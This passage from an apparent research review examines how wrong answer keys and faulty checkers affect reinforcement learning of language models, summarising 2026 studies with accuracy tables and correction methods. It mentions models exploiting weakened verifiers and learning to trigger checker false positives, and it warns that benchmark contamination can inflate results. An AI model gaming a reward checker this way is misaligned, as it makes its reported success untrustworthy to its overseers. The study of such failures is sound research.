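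Audits can also give a warning before training starts. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) weakened an exact checker in seven ways and trained models against each version. Random noise diluted learning, and gaps that left the ranking of responses intact did no harm. The researchers could predict the type of outcome by auditing the checker and running a short trial to measure how often the reward reached its maximum.

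### Wrong answers in the answer key

An answer key can be wrong even if the program that compares answers works perfectly. If the key to a question is wrong, the checker rejects every correct response, so b = 1. It accepts a wrong response only if the response matches the key, so a is the share of wrong responses that match. Then J = 1 − a − 1 = −a. J is negative if the model sometimes gives the key's wrong answer, and training then reinforces the mistake. If the model never gives that answer, J = 0 and the question contributes nothing to training.

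Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, compared the two cases by training Qwen3-4B on 800 maths questions. Some runs used false answers that the model was unlikely to produce, and others used wrong answers from the model's own responses. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks. The untrained model scored 24.8%.

| Share of wrong keys | Answers the model does not produce | Answers the model produces |
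|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Both kinds of error reduced the gains from training, but the model fell below its starting point only when 90% of the keys were wrong and the wrong keys were answers it could produce.

Other studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much harm wrong keys do. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept most of their gains on maths and science even when 70% of the keys were wrong. Llama models on the same subjects and Qwen models on graph puzzles got worse once half the keys were wrong.

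Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found wrong answers much more harmful when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They rechecked a data set of supposedly wrong answers that an earlier study had used to argue that training tolerates bad answers. They removed 16.4% of the questions because the answer was correct or the checking was inadequate. Training on the remaining 12,769 questions gave accuracy 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct answers, and no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required format. Using random numbers as the answer key left the model worse than before training.

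Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human mistakes. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a data set that pairs questions with database queries, and corrected the errors they found in 62% of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

Gupta and Joshi attribute much of the disagreement to the kind of noise. Studies that found training robust, including Plesner's and Lv's, used random flips, whereas Zhu and Kang mainly used wrong answers the model itself had produced. But Rahman and colleagues also used the model's own wrong answers, and some of their models tolerated a great many of them. Several other differences between the studies matter too.

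The studies first differ in what they count as success. Zhu and Kang compare noisy training with clean training, and found losses at every noise level, from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%. Even the model trained entirely on wrong keys beat the untrained one when each had a single attempt at a question, though it did worse when they had several. Rahman and colleagues, who tested noise only up to 90%, ask whether training still improves the model. They can therefore call training robust despite a moderate loss that Zhu and Kang would count as damage.

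Training pushes towards correct reasoning overall only if the share of wrong keys, f, is below a limit that depends on a. Suppose whatever the model learns from one question carries over equally to all the others. A question with a correct key pushes towards correct reasoning with strength 1, and one with a wrong key pushes away from it with strength a. The average push per question is (1 − f) − fa, which is positive if f is below 1/(1 + a). If 30% of a model's wrong responses match the wrong key, a is 0.3 and the limit is 77%. This rough calculation agrees with the Qwen results on maths, but as training makes the wrong answer more common, a rises and the limit falls towards 50%.

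The calculation fails for a model that learns each question separately. Llama fitted the wrong keys almost as quickly as the correct ones, and Rahman and colleagues found that its reasoning often did not support its final answers. When they gave a small Llama model more pretraining on mathematical text and fine-tuned it on worked solutions, it improved on new problems even with 70% wrong keys. Qwen's advantage therefore seems to come from its earlier training.

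That earlier training can also make results look better than they are. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, random rewards, for which J is 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21 points, compared with 29 points for true rewards. Another study found that the model could complete 55% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the test was probably in its training data. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, so the evidence for robustness depends heavily on one model family.

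The training settings differ as well. Rahman and colleagues trained on at most 2,048 questions, after removing those that the model always or never solved. Zhu and Kang used six times as many and did not filter them this way. More data can offset some noise. When Yang and colleagues increased their training set from 800 to 4,000 questions with half of the keys wrong, accuracy rose by 4 points if the model had not produced the wrong keys and by 2 points if it had.

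### Correcting the updates

If a and b are known, backward correction replaces the reward ỹ with (ỹ − a)/J. In GRPO, applying this correction before normalisation has no effect, because subtracting the group average removes the −a and dividing by the standard deviation removes the 1/J. Gupta and Joshi point out that the methods that work apply the correction after normalisation. If J is the same for every question, the correction then only multiplies the reward part of the update by a constant, much as a higher learning rate would.

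A larger step can still help when there is a KL penalty, because it reduces the penalty's relative weight. In the example above, dividing the normalised scores by J = 0.6 would raise the final success rate from 59% to 78%, but it would not restore the clean result because the faulty verdicts still keep σ large. Correcting for J can also help when J differs between questions, such as between languages, because it restores the weight of the questions with the noisiest verdicts.

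El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models and corrected for them, which raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points on maths and up to 1.5 points on code. Gupta and Joshi also describe a forward correction by Xin-Qiang Cai and colleagues that needs only the false-negative rate. Cai's group estimated this rate by sending about 10% of the rejected responses to a small second checker. When the errors depended on the format of the answer, accuracy was 31.2% with the correction and 20.4% without it. With real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

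Zhu and Kang gave this forward correction the true error rates and tested it with half of the answer keys wrong. Neither it nor four other improved algorithms consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all of them scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training. A single pair of error rates cannot repair such data, because J is 1 for questions with a correct key and zero or negative for the rest, and the correction does not identify which questions have wrong keys.

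Yang and colleagues try to repair the keys by replacing a key with the model's most common answer if that answer has stayed the same over several rounds and is becoming more frequent. With half of the keys wrong, the method raised average accuracy from 36.1% to 44.9% when the wrong keys were answers the model did not produce, and from 35.5% to 41.9% when they were answers it did produce. With 90% wrong keys that the model could produce, accuracy was 25.1%, about the same as without training. The method needs the model's most common answers to become correct early on, and it would reinforce a mistake that the model makes consistently.

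None of these corrections has been tested against false positives that the model can learn to trigger. Rescaling the reward by a constant would not stop the model from learning to trigger them, because responses with the triggering feature would still get a higher average reward. Gupta and Joshi found seven studies that tested other defences against such errors during reinforcement learning, including stronger judges and occasional use of a perfect checker. Each study covered one task or a few models.
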